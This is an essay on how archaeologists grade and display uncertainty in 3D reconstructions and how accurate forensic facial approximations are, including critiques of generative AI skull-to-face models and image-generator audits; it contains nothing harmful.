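To distinguish a measured post from an invented rafter in a reconstruction, an archaeologist needs a way to rank the evidence for each part and a way to draw the ranking. Draughtsmen did this long before computers. *Building a Reflexive Space for Scientific Dialogue* (Neaga, Derycke and Lo Buglio 2026) reproduces a drawing of a temple of Isis that Giovanni Battista Piranesi made around 1756. He drew the conjectural parts differently from the attested remains and stated that the reconstruction was only a hypothesis. Archaeologists now do much the same, with more grades and usually in colour.

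### Scales of evidence

A scale of evidence, often colour-coded, ranks each part of a reconstruction by the strength of the evidence for it. The makers of Byzantium 1200, a project to model the city as it stood around 1200, coloured a few of their buildings this way. Aparicio Resco and Figueiredo (2016), in *El grado de evidencia histórico-arqueológica de las reconstrucciones virtuales*, found no publication explaining the method, so they tested it on their own work and settled on a scale of ten levels. Its colours run from cool at level 1, the weakest evidence, to warm at level 10, the strongest.

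They applied the scale to the Bejanque gate tower, part of the medieval wall of Guadalajara in Spain. The one arch that still stands gets level 9 because later builders modified it. The body of the tower gets level 8 because a detailed plan, an elevation and a photograph survive. The battlements get level 5 because they rest on a few details in a drawing of the town from 1565. The walls on either side get level 2, by analogy with a stretch excavated elsewhere in the town. The modellers took the shape of the ground from a laser survey, but it also gets level 2 because that part of the city has changed so much since the Middle Ages.

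Aparicio Resco and Figueiredo leave the choice of level to the researcher. Architects at the University of Bologna wanted grades that depend less on who assigns them. In *Multi-Feature Uncertainty Analysis for Urban-Scale Hypothetical 3D Reconstructions*, Apollonio, Fallavollita and colleagues (2024) graded a model of Piazza delle Erbe, the medieval marketplace in Verona, according to which sources exist, who made them and how much detail they give.

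| Level | Basis for the feature | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey of surviving remains | 0–14% |
| 2 | Clear drawings, photographs or texts about the building itself | 14–28% |
| 3 | Such sources exist but are flawed or lack detail; other work by the same designer fills the gap | 28–43% |
| 4 | As level 3, but work by other designers fills the gap | 43–57% |
| 5 | No usable source on the building itself; other work by the same designer | 57–71% |
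| 6 | No usable source on the building itself; work by other designers | 71–86% |
| 7 | Personal knowledge, with no source cited | 86–100% |

An eighth category, abstention, covers anything the modellers left unsolved and doesn't count towards the average. The grader finds the right level by following a flow chart of yes/no questions, starting with whether a survey of the remains gives enough detail. Who designed a building matters for a villa by Palladio but seldom for a medieval house, so a five-level version, which the team used in Verona, merges the levels that differ only in authorship. On the full scale, the road in the Roman street from the earlier sections would be level 1, and shutters copied from a better-preserved town would be level 6.

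The Verona team graded each building's geometry, construction, surface appearance and position separately. More than half of the buildings had adequate documentation for geometry and position. Direct sources for colour and texture were almost always missing, but the model was made for a film that needed photorealistic walls, so the team photographed other buildings of the same period and area and used their surfaces. A single grade per building would have hidden that accurately placed walls had surfaces taken from other buildings.

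Other scales measure slightly different things. Cazzaro, in *DFG viewer and uncertainty scale*, grades a model of the medieval synagogue at Speyer in Germany by the work needed to rebuild each element. The four levels are survey of what still stands, deduction from sources about the building, analogy with similar buildings, and hypothesis without sources. Neaga and his co-authors modelled the dining room of the Palais Stoclet in Brussels, which researchers cannot currently enter, and graded how they used each source for each element's shape, dimensions, position and materials. Green means they copied the information directly, yellow that they interpreted it, and red that they extrapolated with little or no evidence.

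When several documents bear on the same aspect, that aspect gets the colour that most of them received, and a three-way tie becomes yellow. This rule is easy to repeat, but it gives every document equal weight. If one dated plan states the width of a column and two photographs only allow an estimate, the rule makes the width yellow even though the plan settles it.

### How far graders agree

Apollonio and colleagues call a scale objective if two people who grade the same model independently reach comparable results. They didn't test this, and suggest an evaluation by expert users as future work. The flow chart probably does narrow the differences between graders, but some of its questions still need judgement. At Bejanque, for example, a grader who saw a good laser survey of the ground could answer yes to the first question and assign the lowest uncertainty, whereas Aparicio Resco and Figueiredo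 gave the ground nearly the lowest grade for evidence. The chart can resolve this disagreement only if its definitions specify whether a survey of today's ground counts as evidence for the medieval ground.

*Making 4D*, a University of Amsterdam report, describes the degree of certainty as "a more subjective assessment" than the level of detail, because it combines the reliability of the sources with the type of inference drawn from them. That is a reason to measure the disagreement. Several archaeologists could grade the same model without consulting one another, and a researcher could then calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

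κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of elements on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 60% of the elements and chance would produce 30%, κ is about 0.43, which is moderate agreement at best. For a ranked scale, the researcher should use weighted κ, which treats a gap of one level as a smaller disagreement than a gap of five. If a reconstruction comes without such figures, readers should treat its colours as one team's considered opinion.

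### The average for a whole building

Apollonio and colleagues also combine the grades into one figure for the whole model. They first average the four features of each element, then weight each element by its volume:

U = Σ(Vᵢ · uᵢ) / Σ Vᵢ

The average uncertainty of a reconstruction, weighted by volume, is ΣVᵢuᵢ / ΣVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the volume of element i and uᵢ is its uncertainty. Suppose a model of a temple has a base of 50 cubic metres at 10% uncertainty, columns totalling 30 cubic metres at 40%, and a roof of 20 cubic metres at 90%. Its average uncertainty is (500 + 1,200 + 1,800) / 100 = 35%.

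The weighting stops the result from depending on how the modeller divided up the building. A plain average of the three parts is about 47%. If the modeller had treated the columns as ten separate parts, each at 40%, the plain average would fall to about 42% for the same temple and evidence. The volume-weighted average is 35% either way.

Volume is a crude measure of importance, so a second formula adds a relevance factor r, which the modeller chooses for each element:

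U = Σ(Vᵢ · rᵢ · uᵢ) / Σ(Vᵢ · rᵢ)

If the roof counts double, the numerator becomes 500 + 1,200 + 3,600 = 5,300, the denominator becomes 120, and the average rises to about 44%. In Verona, the first formula gave about 53%. The team then gave the residential buildings, which were bulky but less important to the project, a relevance of 0.25, and the figure dropped to about 28%. The evidence was the same in both calculations, so anyone who publishes the second figure should publish the factors with it.

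A temple with every part at 35% would have the same score as this one, whose base is well documented and whose roof is almost entirely invented. Small elements also barely affect the average. If the archaeologist adds a half-cubic-metre cult statue that is entirely invented, and so graded 100%, the average rises only to 35.3%, although visitors would probably look at the statue first. The roof of the Speyer synagogue is hypothetical in shape, dimensions and texture, but the building as a whole averages level 3, deduction. Cazzaro points out that in a coarser model of the whole city, the entire building would carry that grade.

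The percentages are ranks, not probabilities. Apollonio and colleagues obtain them by dividing 100 by the number of levels, so a roof at 90% has the weakest kind of basis, but not necessarily a 90% chance of being wrong. Averaging them also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The score is useful for comparing two models graded in the same way, or for tracking one model as new finds come in, but it is a poor choice for a museum panel.

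### The Extended Matrix

A grade doesn't include the evidence behind it, so someone who sees a yellow wall may want to know which drawing or ruin it is based on. That information belongs in the paradata, the record of the reasoning. In *Paradata*, Baker explains that he and his colleagues wanted every element to have a recorded reason, even if the reason was only "required to complete the scene", and that makers should remove any element they could not justify. The rule was a response to modellers of the time adding props and effects late in a project to make a scene look realistic, often without research or notes. Those additions then passed for findings.

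Baker's idea can be applied in different formats. The Speyer team filled in a sheet for each element with its sources, level and a short argument, and kept screenshots of the modelling steps. The Extended Matrix, which Emanuel Demetrescu developed at Italy's National Research Council (CNR), is more formal. In *Archaeological stratigraphy as a formal language for virtual reconstruction. Theory and practice* (2015), Demetrescu proposed recording reconstructions in a language that archaeologists already used for excavations.

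Excavators number every layer, wall and pit as a stratigraphic unit. They then draw a Harris Matrix, a diagram whose lines connect each unit to the ones that came before and after it. The Extended Matrix adds virtual stratigraphic units for things the archaeologist believes existed but did not find. Dotted lines connect each virtual unit's properties, such as height, material or colour, to the sources that support them.

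For the upper wall of one of the Roman shops, for example, the archaeologist might create a virtual unit and give it a height of three metres. She links the height to a note explaining that footings this wide usually carried walls of about that height. She links the note to D.01, the excavation report that gives the width of the footings, and D.02, a survey of a similar building that still stands. If someone later shows that the building in D.02 is medieval, she can find every property that relied on it. Unlike colour on the wall alone, the graph shows which guesses depend on other guesses, as the London Charter recommends.

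*From Field Archaeology to Virtual Reconstruction* (Demetrescu and Ferdani 2021) divides the work into five steps. The team first collects and numbers its sources. It then draws the matrix of the surviving remains and models each unit as a simple block, called a proxy, over a 3D scan of the site. Next, it adds the virtual units, with their own proxies, and outside experts can review the result. A modeller builds the detailed version, with materials and textures, only after this step. Finally, the team publishes the models with the graph, the list of sources and a written explanation.

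The experts therefore debate a plain block model before anyone makes a realistic one. At a villa outside Porta Marina in Ostia, the team stopped at the block model and left the realistic version to later partners. At the Amba Aradam site, the team had to reconstruct before the study of the layers had ended because of the schedule, and revised its hypothesis when the final documentation arrived.

The matrix records each unit separately because colouring a model only by type of source leaves no record of how archaeologists blended several sources into one wall, as CNR's *Why a stratigraphic granularity in virtual reconstruction* explains. *Towards the definition of Transformation Stratigraphic Unit (TSU)* (Scopinaro, Demetrescu and Berto, 2024) proposed a further type of unit, which Neaga's team describes as recording changes and interventions over time.

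Neaga and his co-authors object that the Extended Matrix suits excavations better than buildings reconstructed at a single date, where the order of events matters less than how far the model is from its sources. They add that it doesn't show expert disagreement in the 3D model. The criticism is fair of the display, which shows only what kind of support a part has. A reader has to open the graph to judge how good that support is.

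*An Integrated and Open-Access Plugin for Uncertainty Assessment* (Apollonio, Fallavollita and Foschi, 2025) describes an add-on for the free modelling program Blender that applies the seven-level scale and calculates both averages, though someone still has to read the excavation report. The paper also notes that the field has no shared standards.

### Ways of drawing doubt

False colour, which uses colour to mark a grade instead of the material, can show more levels than most other methods. The choice of colours matters because light and shade in a 3D scene change how bright a surface looks. When Cazzaro tried a greyscale on the synagogue, the two slopes of the roof came out as different greys even though they had the same grade. Apollonio and colleagues therefore use widely spaced hues and light the scene with soft white light. People with impaired colour vision need another palette, or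 patterns such as stripes and dots.

The different schemes use the same colours for opposite meanings.

| Method | Number of grades | Red or warm colours | Blue or cool colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparicio Resco and Figueiredo | 10 | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
| Apollonio and colleagues | 7, 5 or 3 | Highest uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
| Cazzaro | 4 | Hypothesis without sources | Surveyed remains |
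| Neaga and colleagues | 3 | Extrapolation | Not used |
| Extended Matrix, as in Demetrescu and Ferdani | 5 types, unranked | Surviving structures | Hypothetical completion of those structures |

Apollonio and colleagues argue for using red to mark doubt because people across cultures associate it with danger and error, so visitors who skip the legend may still guess its meaning. In *Proposal for the improvement and modification in the scale of evidence*, Ortiz-Cordero, León Pastor and Hidalgo Fernández (2018) reduced the number of levels in the Byzantium 1200 scale and changed its colours. Until the field settles on one scheme, a coloured reconstruction without its legend can mislead more than an uncoloured one, because viewers may mistake the invented parts for the certain ones.

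Transparency is easier to understand but can show less. A solid column under a transparent roof clearly separates what survives from what doesn't, but Cazzaro found that people can hardly tell several degrees of transparency apart. A modeller can add another category by combining solid and transparent surfaces with wireframe, which shows only an object's edges. A sketchy style, like the loose brushwork in Johnson's townscape, suggests that the whole picture is provisional but doesn't grade the footings and shutters separately. A modeller can mix styles by placing a photographic scan of the surviving walls inside a plain model of the rest.

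Alternative versions of a reconstruction can show competing possibilities, which colour grades do not. In 1759 a writer named Litzel described round windows in the north wall of the Speyer synagogue. An earlier reconstruction had overlooked them and showed windows of another shape. Cazzaro's team made a second model with round windows. The colours on the two models are identical because the grade measures only how weak the evidence for the windows is.

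A museum can keep its attractive picture and still show uncertainty by offering a switch between views. The researchers who advised on the earlier Speyer reconstruction wanted to show viewers where the daring hypotheses began, but the demand for an atmospheric model left them little room to do so. The designers faded between the present-day ruin and the finished synagogue, which distinguished the surviving parts from the rebuilt ones but did not separate well-documented rebuilding from speculation. A switch from the realistic model to the coloured blocks of the Extended Matrix would show both distinctions. Only tests on viewers can establish whether visitors understand any of these displays.

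### Marking regions of a flat image

All of these methods grade individual parts of a reconstruction. A modeller builds a column as a separate object, so software can colour it, measure its volume or hide it. A generated image consists of pixels that are not labelled as part of a column. Baker wrote that "nothing spontaneously exists in the digital domain", which holds for a modelled scene because somebody had to build or place each thing, but a generator can add things that nobody built or placed.

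The Verona team's method can be used to grade a flat picture. The team exported a plain white view of the square and a second image in which each group of buildings was a flat patch of colour, so that they did not need to render the scene again for each feature. They recoloured the patches by grade in photo-editing software and laid them over the white view. An archaeologist could do the same with a generated street by tracing the road, the footings, the shutters and the figures, then grading each region. Software that finds objects in pictures could trace the outlines, but the archaeologist would still have to assign the grades, because the software has no information about the excavation.

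She would need to grade several features for each region, as the Verona team did. The road in the picture may have the right width and position, while the generator invented the wheel ruts. One green patch over the whole road would make the ruts look as if they were based on the excavation too. The volume-weighted average has no equivalent either. She could weight the regions by their area in the picture, but then a closer view of the shutters would raise the street's average uncertainty even though the evidence hadn't changed.

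### Why different outputs do not measure historical uncertainty

An archaeologist can't find out how much historians know by running the same prompt a hundred times and counting what varies. A detail can appear every time and still be doubtful, or vary even though it is well established. The La Draga researchers proposed counting variation to find out how much a prompt had fixed, which is a sensible use of it.

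Suppose that the trench in Roman Britain leaves folding shutters, upright planks and an open counter equally plausible as shopfronts, while red plaster shows that the lower walls were red. Under the entropy formula from the La Draga proposal, the historical uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the shopfronts and zero for the walls. Now suppose that 98 of a hundred generated pictures show shutters, one shows planks and one shows a counter, because shutters dominate the films and paintings in the training data. The prompt didn't mention plaster, so 40 pictures have red walls, 40 white and 20 yellow. The entropy of the pictures is about 0.16 bits for the shopfronts and 1.52 bits for the walls. The generator's output therefore makes the shopfronts look nearly certain and the wall colour very uncertain, although the archaeologist knows the wall colour and can't tell which shopfront is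 right.

These figures are invented, but the cause applies generally. How much the pictures vary depends on the training data, the prompt, the starting noise and settings such as how strongly the program follows the prompt. Changing that last setting can make the pictures more alike without any change in the excavated evidence. Running the prompt ten thousand times would only measure the model's tendencies more precisely. A shopfront that never appeared in the training pictures may never appear in the output, however plausible an archaeologist finds it.

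A model trained on enough good scholarship might vary most where scholars are least sure. Researchers could test this on sites excavated after the model's training ended, by generating many pictures of each site from what was known before the excavation and comparing them with the finds. Features that appear in 70% of the pictures should be right about 70% of the time. Unless a model has passed such a test for a similar period and type of site, the variation among its pictures does not show how certain a feature is.

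Showing several versions can still help viewers see that a picture is one possibility among others, provided that someone has a reason for each version, as Cazzaro's team did for the round windows at Speyer.

### Generating over a documented model

The best time to use a generator is probably after the third step of the Extended Matrix, when the blocks and their sources exist. The archaeologist chooses a viewpoint and exports the block model as a depth map, a grey picture whose shades show how far away each surface is. Some generators accept such a map with the prompt and follow it when they place walls and roofs. She also exports a picture of the blocks from the same viewpoint, with each unit in its own flat colour. Because the two exports line up, she can trace a region of the finished image back to a numbered unit and its sources.

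This carries over the grades for position and geometry if the generator followed the map, which she should check by laying the block outlines over the result. It doesn't carry over any grade for the surfaces. The Verona team also lacked evidence for surfaces, but it could name the buildings whose walls it had photographed. For a generated wall, she should record that the software supplied the texture and that no identified source supports it, unless she prompted for red plaster and can cite the fragments.

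She can also use the generator only for the conjectural parts of the image. Many image tools let a user mark an area and redraw only that, so she can start from a photograph of the excavated footings and mark everything above them. Some tools slightly alter the rest of the picture too, so she should paste the original pixels back outside the marked area. The marked area is then a record of what the software added, though it doesn't show how accurate those additions are.

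The people in the street have no blocks or numbers. She can leave them out, or give the whole crowd a single entry that states Baker's minimal reason, that the scene required them, and notes that no evidence from the site supports their faces, clothes or positions.

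## Blind tests of faces rebuilt from skulls

An excavated skull provides some evidence of a person's face, whereas there is no evidence for the faces in a reconstructed street. Police forces use facial approximation, which estimates a face from a skull, when they cannot identify a body in other ways, and museums commission approximations of ancient people. To test the method, researchers can give a practitioner a skull, or a scan of one, from a person whose face is on record. They withhold the face until the approximation is finished, then compare the two.

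### From skull to face

The practitioner starts by estimating the person's sex, age and ancestry. *Recognizability of Demographically Altered Computerized Facial Approximations* (2023) gives success rates of about 98% for sex and 87% for ancestry when the skeleton is complete. If errors in the two are independent, about one profile in seven gets sex or ancestry wrong before facial modeling begins.

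The practitioner uses these estimates to look up average tissue depths for people of that sex and ancestry, then fixes pegs of those lengths to set points on the skull. *A blind accuracy assessment of computer-modelled forensic facial reconstruction* (Wilkinson, Rynn and colleagues, 2006) describes the next steps in a version that uses virtual clay. The practitioner puts eyeballs in the sockets and reshapes sixteen facial muscles from a digital library to fit the skull. The practitioner then adjusts a nose and ears from a library of scans, and adds a layer of fat and skin last.

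Numerical rules help size the facial features from the skull. Miranda, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) list the ones they used in *Assessment of accuracy and recognition of three-dimensional computerized forensic craniofacial reconstruction*. The nasal opening in the bone is about three fifths as wide as the nose, the distance between the canine teeth is about 75% of the width of the mouth, and lip height is 26% of mouth width. If the opening is 24 millimetres wide and the canines are 39 millimetres apart, the reconstructed nose will be 40 millimetres wide, the mouth 52 millimetres wide and the lips about 13.5 millimetres high.

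The skull gives much better evidence for some features than for others.

| Feature | What the skull indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Position in the socket | Colour |
| Nose | Width and approximate projection | Shape of the tip, which is cartilage |
| Mouth | Width, from the teeth | Fullness of the lips, beyond an average proportion |
| Ears | Position | Most of the shape |
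| Cheeks and jaw | Underlying contour | How fat or thin the person was |
| Skin and hair | Nothing about colour or style | Everything a viewer sees |

The depth tables average over many people, so a thin person's face tends to come out too full. According to *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* (Stephan, Caple and colleagues, 2018), equations that adjust the depths to the measurements of the individual skull did no better than the averages in tests on new people.

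### Recognition tests

Wilkinson and colleagues review early tests in which researchers compared facial approximations with death masks or photographs of corpses and reached contradictory conclusions. In 1940 the Russian anthropologist Mikhail Gerasimov declared all twelve of his own reconstructed heads true to life. Later researchers instead asked volunteers to pick the real face from a line-up.

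Stephan and Henneberg (2001), in *Building faces from dry skulls*, tested sixteen facial approximations, made by applying four common methods to each of four skulls. Thirty-seven assessors tried to find each person among ten photographs. They recognised only one of the sixteen faces significantly more often than chance, and they picked the wrong person in 403 of the 592 attempts. Wilkinson and colleagues give the hit rate as 6%, or about 36 correct answers, so the assessors presumably named nobody in the other 150 or so attempts. Stephan and Henneberg concluded that the technique was highly inaccurate and that investigators should use it only when all other methods had failed.

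Five years later Wilkinson and colleagues reported a far better result. The FBI supplied CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) of a living man and woman in their twenties, and two practitioners built the faces without seeing the originals. Fifty-two volunteers compared each face with a line-up of five, and 70% of their choices were correct.

The line-ups differed in size, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. If h is the hit rate and c is the rate expected from guessing, (h − c) / (1 − c) estimates the share of judges who recognised the face, assuming the others guessed. The table gives this estimate for the two studies and for three earlier ones that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. Snow and colleagues tested clay heads of a man and a woman in 1970, and Wilkinson and Whittaker tested the faces of five girls in 2002. Bruce and colleagues (1991) used a laser scan of a living man's face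 rather than a face rebuilt from a skull, and asked volunteers to find him among four photographs.

| Test | Faces in line-up | Chance | Correct | Correct after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues, woman | 7 | 14% | 25% | 12% |
| Snow and colleagues, man | 7 | 14% | 68% | 63% |
| Bruce and colleagues, exact scan | 4 | 25% | 51% | 35% |
| Stephan and Henneberg | 10 | 10% | 6% | None |
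| Wilkinson and Whittaker | 10 | 10% | 44% | 38% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 5 | 20% | 70% | 63% |

The scan in the Bruce test had exactly the right shape, yet only about a third of the judges recognised it. A plain surface is hard to match to a photograph, so an approximation can fail such a test even if its shape is good. The volunteers in the 2006 study had an easier task because the line-up showed grey surface scans that looked much like the approximations. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the score.

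The choice of the other faces also affects the results. When ten new volunteers looked at the 2006 line-ups without the approximations, none thought the man stood out, but eight picked out the woman, who had a wider face or a more distinctive nose than the others. Because their scans of the other people were incomplete, the researchers had also attached the target's own ears and back of the head to every face in each line-up. Ear shape, one of the hardest features to estimate from bone, therefore couldn't mislead anyone.

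All these judges were strangers to the person, whereas the police hope to reach a relative or friend. People rely more on hair and other outer features when they look at an unfamiliar face, according to psychological research cited in *The Doppelgänger effect?* (Smith and Wilkinson, 2024). Strangers therefore depend most on the features for which the skull gives least evidence, so testing them may underestimate how well a relative or friend would recognise the face. But a line-up also makes the task easier by giving the judges only a handful of faces to choose from, while a member of the public who sees a police appeal has no list.

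A successful identification doesn't show that the rebuilt face was accurate. Stephan and colleagues point out that an appeal can work because someone recognises a tie or a necklace, or because the publicity reaches the right person, and that one lucky call is enough. Even when judges beat chance in controlled tests, recognition rates are typically below 35%, while the best achievable rate is 90% or more.

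### Distance from the real face

Researchers can also lay an approximation over a scan of the real face and measure the distance between the two surfaces. In the study by Wilkinson and colleagues, about 62% of the man's approximated face and 54% of the woman's were within 2.6 millimetres of the real one. Miranda and colleagues did the same for four living Brazilians and found 63% to 74% within 2.5 millimetres. *A computerized facial approximation method for Homo sapiens* (2023) reports an average error of 1.79 millimetres for an automated method, with 35 of 48 test faces under 2 millimetres. Some of the error in these tests may come from the scans, because people lie down in a CT scanner, which makes their cheeks sag.

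A rebuilt face can have small surface errors and still not look like the person. Miranda and colleagues gave their four faces to Picasa, a photo-storage program with face recognition, which matched only two to the right person, although all four had similar errors. Stephan and colleagues explain that a slight change around the eyes can make a face look like someone else while barely changing the percentage for the whole surface.

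Smith and Wilkinson tested reconstructed faces for both shape and resemblance. Thirteen practitioners from seven countries worked from the same scan of a living man's skull and produced fourteen faces by sketching, sculpting or computer. The face made by an automated system was closest in shape, with 59% of its surface within 2 millimetres of the man's own. Someone who knew him well gave that face 1 out of 5 for resemblance, and gave the CT scan of his actual face the same mark.

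All three sketches scored 3 or 4, but only two of the eleven three-dimensional models did. The sketches showed skin texture and hair, which nobody can predict from bone. Only one person rated the images, and they showed only one subject, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the low mark for the real scan shows that a correct shape may not be enough, even for someone who knows the face.

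### What to call it and how to present it

These results help explain the argument over names. "Reconstruction" suggests that the practitioner has recovered the person's face, while "approximation" presents the result as an estimate. *Forensic facial reconstruction* (2025) lists five names in use, including "reproduction", "restoration" and "recreation". Smith and Wilkinson prefer "facial depiction", but Stephan and colleagues use that term for a separate practice that they classify entirely as art. A museum can avoid the confusion by writing "an estimate of this person's face, based on the skull".

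Advice on hair, skin and expression also varies. Miranda and colleagues left their reconstructions bald and grey with closed eyes, because the wrong hair or skin colour can prevent recognition. Smith and Wilkinson told their practitioners to leave out hair and expression, but after seeing the results recommended open eyes, eyebrows and added textures. When the hair is unknown, they suggest showing several versions or blurring it. They present this as guidance and call for standards, so forensic artists do not yet share a single rule.

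The two approaches suit different purposes. The police want someone to recognise the face, and a guessed hairstyle may help. A museum can't justify guessed hair in the same way, because no visitor could recognise a Bronze Age woman. Its best argument for adding hair is that a bald head is misleading too, since visitors may think the person had no hair.

*Whole-genome ancestry of an Old Kingdom Egyptian* (2025) takes a cautious approach to reconstructing a man's face. Its researchers had his skull and a genome that indicated his probable population of origin, but judged that they had no evidence for his skin or hair colour. They therefore showed the face in black and white without hair, and warned readers not to treat it as a portrait.

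### Early hominins

The method has much weaker support when applied to hominins, the human lineage since its split from the other apes. *Visual Depictions of Our Evolutionary Past* (Campbell, Vinas and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 860 hominin reconstructions in European and Australian museums, which found that versions of the same individual differed in both surface appearance and body proportions. Most of the reconstructions came without rigorous justification.

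Campbell and his co-authors had the same problem in their own studio. The sculptor Gabriel Vinas modelled the Taung child, a young *Australopithecus* from South Africa, by anatomical intuition. A year later he made a second model from the same fossil under the supervision of the anatomist Maciej Henneberg. The first version has a more projecting mouth and larger ears and looks like an ape, while the second looks much more human.

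They then tried to replace intuition with equations for Lucy, the *Australopithecus* skeleton from Ethiopia. Most of her skull is missing, so they had to shrink a composite male skull to fit her jaw. The equations, which came from modern humans, predicted negative flesh thickness at some points. A linear formula can do this when it is applied outside the range it was fitted to. For example, if depth equals 0.2 times the width of the skull minus 18 millimetres, a skull 130 millimetres wide gets 8 millimetres of flesh, but one 85 millimetres wide gets −1. Campbell and his co-authors replaced the impossible values with values from neighbouring points, and they do not consider the result an improvement on the Lucy they made by intuition.

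The equations gave negative values for Lucy, so anyone could see that they had failed. By contrast, an image generator would return a plausible face for her every time, however little evidence there was. For a Neanderthal, whose skull is closer to ours, the equations gave no negative values, and the face resembled those made by other practitioners. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because practitioners who all rely on modern human data may share the same errors.

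### Skin colour from DNA

DNA can provide evidence of colouring that bone cannot. Geneticists read a few dozen points in the genome that affect pigmentation, and a statistical model trained on living people converts them into probabilities for categories of eye, hair and skin colour. In a 2017 paper, Susan Walsh and colleagues tested such a model for skin colour on 2,025 people from 31 populations. They reported the area under the curve, which for "dark" is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dark-skinned person than to someone from another category. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With three categories, the model scored 0.97 for light skin, 0.83 for dark and 0.96 for dark to black. With five, it scored only 0.72 to 0.74 for very pale, pale and intermediate skin.

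A dispute arose over Cheddar Man after such a prediction was made into a face. He died about 10,000 years ago, and his skeleton was found in a Somerset cave in 1903. In February 2018 the Natural History Museum and University College London announced that his DNA pointed to dark skin and blue eyes, and a television documentary showed a head with both, made by the Dutch model-makers Adrie and Alfons Kennis. Many newspapers reported his skin colour as fact. Walsh, who had worked on the prediction, then told *New Scientist* that dark skin was Cheddar Man's most probable colouring, not a certainty.

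That caution is justified because old DNA is damaged, and a model trained on living people may miss variants that affected skin colour in ancient populations but have since become rare. Even so, Cheddar Man's skin was probably dark. Earlier heads showed him with lighter skin without any DNA evidence, so doubts about the new head are no reason to go back to the old ones.

A model-maker still has to choose an exact skin tone. Campbell and colleagues reasoned that both Lucy and the Taung child needed dark skin to protect them from the African sun, but the heads they made have different tones, one closer to a bonobo's and the other to that of people native to southern Africa. A caption for either could explain the reasoning for dark skin and add that the particular shade is conjecture.

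*Facing the Unknown* (2025) describes a forensic project that could test how much colour helps. The researchers made grey approximations of faces from skulls, then coloured versions using hair, eye and skin colours predicted from DNA. They plan to compare both sets with photographs of the people when they were alive.

### AI models that turn skulls into faces

Since 2024 several teams have used generative AI for the whole process. *Skull-to-Face* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates a textured face that matches the person's estimated profile, then adjusts it to fit the skull using tissue depths. A user can change the depths to see other plausible faces for the same skull.

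Testing these models fairly is difficult because few people have both a skull scan and a face image that researchers may use. Prasad and Singh (2025), in *Investigating Generative AI models for Forensic Craniofacial Reconstruction*, collected front and side X-rays and photographs of 51 volunteers and set aside 20 of the 102 pairs at random for testing. A model could therefore train on someone's front view and be tested on the same person's profile, so a good result could partly come from having trained on the same people.

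*Cranio-Diff* (Prasad, Gurjar and colleagues, 2026) split its data by person, with 108 people for training and 12 for testing, so that no one appeared in both sets. Its diffusion model generates a face from a skull X-ray and a text prompt that gives age, sex, head position and body fat. Face-recognition software then searched a gallery for the person in each generated face. The right person appeared in the top ten 69% of the time in a gallery of 100 images, and 49% of the time in a gallery of 200.

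The 69% is hard to interpret because the gallery held several images of the right person. If it held one, a random ranking would put that image in the top ten 10% of the time. With five images, the chance that at least one would appear there is 42%, and with nine it is 63%. The researchers also report an area under the curve of about 0.74, which doesn't depend on the size of the gallery. However, the prompt supplied the person's sex, and a program that knew only that would score 0.75 in a gallery with equal numbers of men and women. To find out what the skull contributes, the researchers would have to run the search with the same prompt and either no X-ray or another person's X-ray.

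The comparison faces were also partly artificial. The team used Google's Gemini to remove hair and beards, and generated versions of each person at three ages and three body weights. Volunteers checked that each person was still recognisable, but these versions are not photographs of how anyone looked. Prasad and colleagues call the output a "probabilistic approximation" and say it should not replace standard methods of identification.

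### What the photographic finish adds

A generator adds pores, eyelashes and a direct gaze, none of which comes from the skull. One of the scores in *Cranio-Diff* measures how closely generated images resemble real photographs as a group, so a convincing picture of the wrong person can score well. The higher marks for textured sketches in Smith and Wilkinson's study suggest that surface detail can also make a face seem a better likeness. The textures may have suited the man because the practitioners knew his age and ancestry, or the sketches may have looked more like a person than the grey models did.

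That study measured resemblance but not judges' confidence, and only one of the practitioners made both a sketch and a model. A better test would show half the judges a plain grey version of one approximation and the other half a photographic version, then ask everyone to pick from a line-up and rate how sure they are. It is reasonable to suspect that the photographic version would make judges surer without making them right more often, but no one has yet run this test.

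### From the laboratory to the museum

The tests support labelling each feature of an approximation separately. A museum could write that the position of the eyes and the width of the nose come from the skull, that the tip of the nose and the ears are estimates, and that the hair is invented. It could show a plain version beside the coloured one, or two versions with different hair and weight. It should not quote a figure such as "70% accurate", because the figure is how often strangers chose the right face from a line-up of five.

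Nobody can repeat these tests for most historical people, because photography began in the nineteenth century and a painted portrait reflects what the painter and sitter wanted as well as how the sitter looked. In the 1890s anatomists modelled a face over a cast of Johann Sebastian Bach's skull, but they could compare it only with paintings. Tissue depths from modern people may also be wrong for a population that ate differently or died younger, and buried skulls are often broken. Results from intact scans of living volunteers are therefore closer to a best case than to an error rate for a Roman or medieval face. Lucy's species left no soft tissue, so practitioners cannot estimate how large the error in its reconstructed faces is.

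## Audits of what image generators get wrong about the past

Auditors of image generators can rarely compare a picture with its actual subject, as researchers did with rebuilt faces, because no photographs exist of a seventeenth-century kitchen or a Neanderthal camp. Instead, they have checked generated images against lists of likely anachronisms, the criteria of architectural historians, a century of scholarly abstracts and measured museum objects. The results depend strongly on which standard they use. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these audits, but the errors suggest what to look for in newer ones.

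### Anachronisms and default styles

The largest of these audits, *Synthetic History*, uses HistVis, a set of 30,000 generated images. The prompts combine 100 activities common to most periods, such as cooking, praying and ironing clothes, with ten periods: the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. A typical prompt is "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), its successor Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten images per prompt.

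To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier to sort pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and counted photographs with little colour separately as monochrome. The classifier was right about 89% of the time on test images. The style-dominance score is the share of a model's images for one period that have the most common style:

VSD(m, t) = maxₛ Pₘ(s | t)

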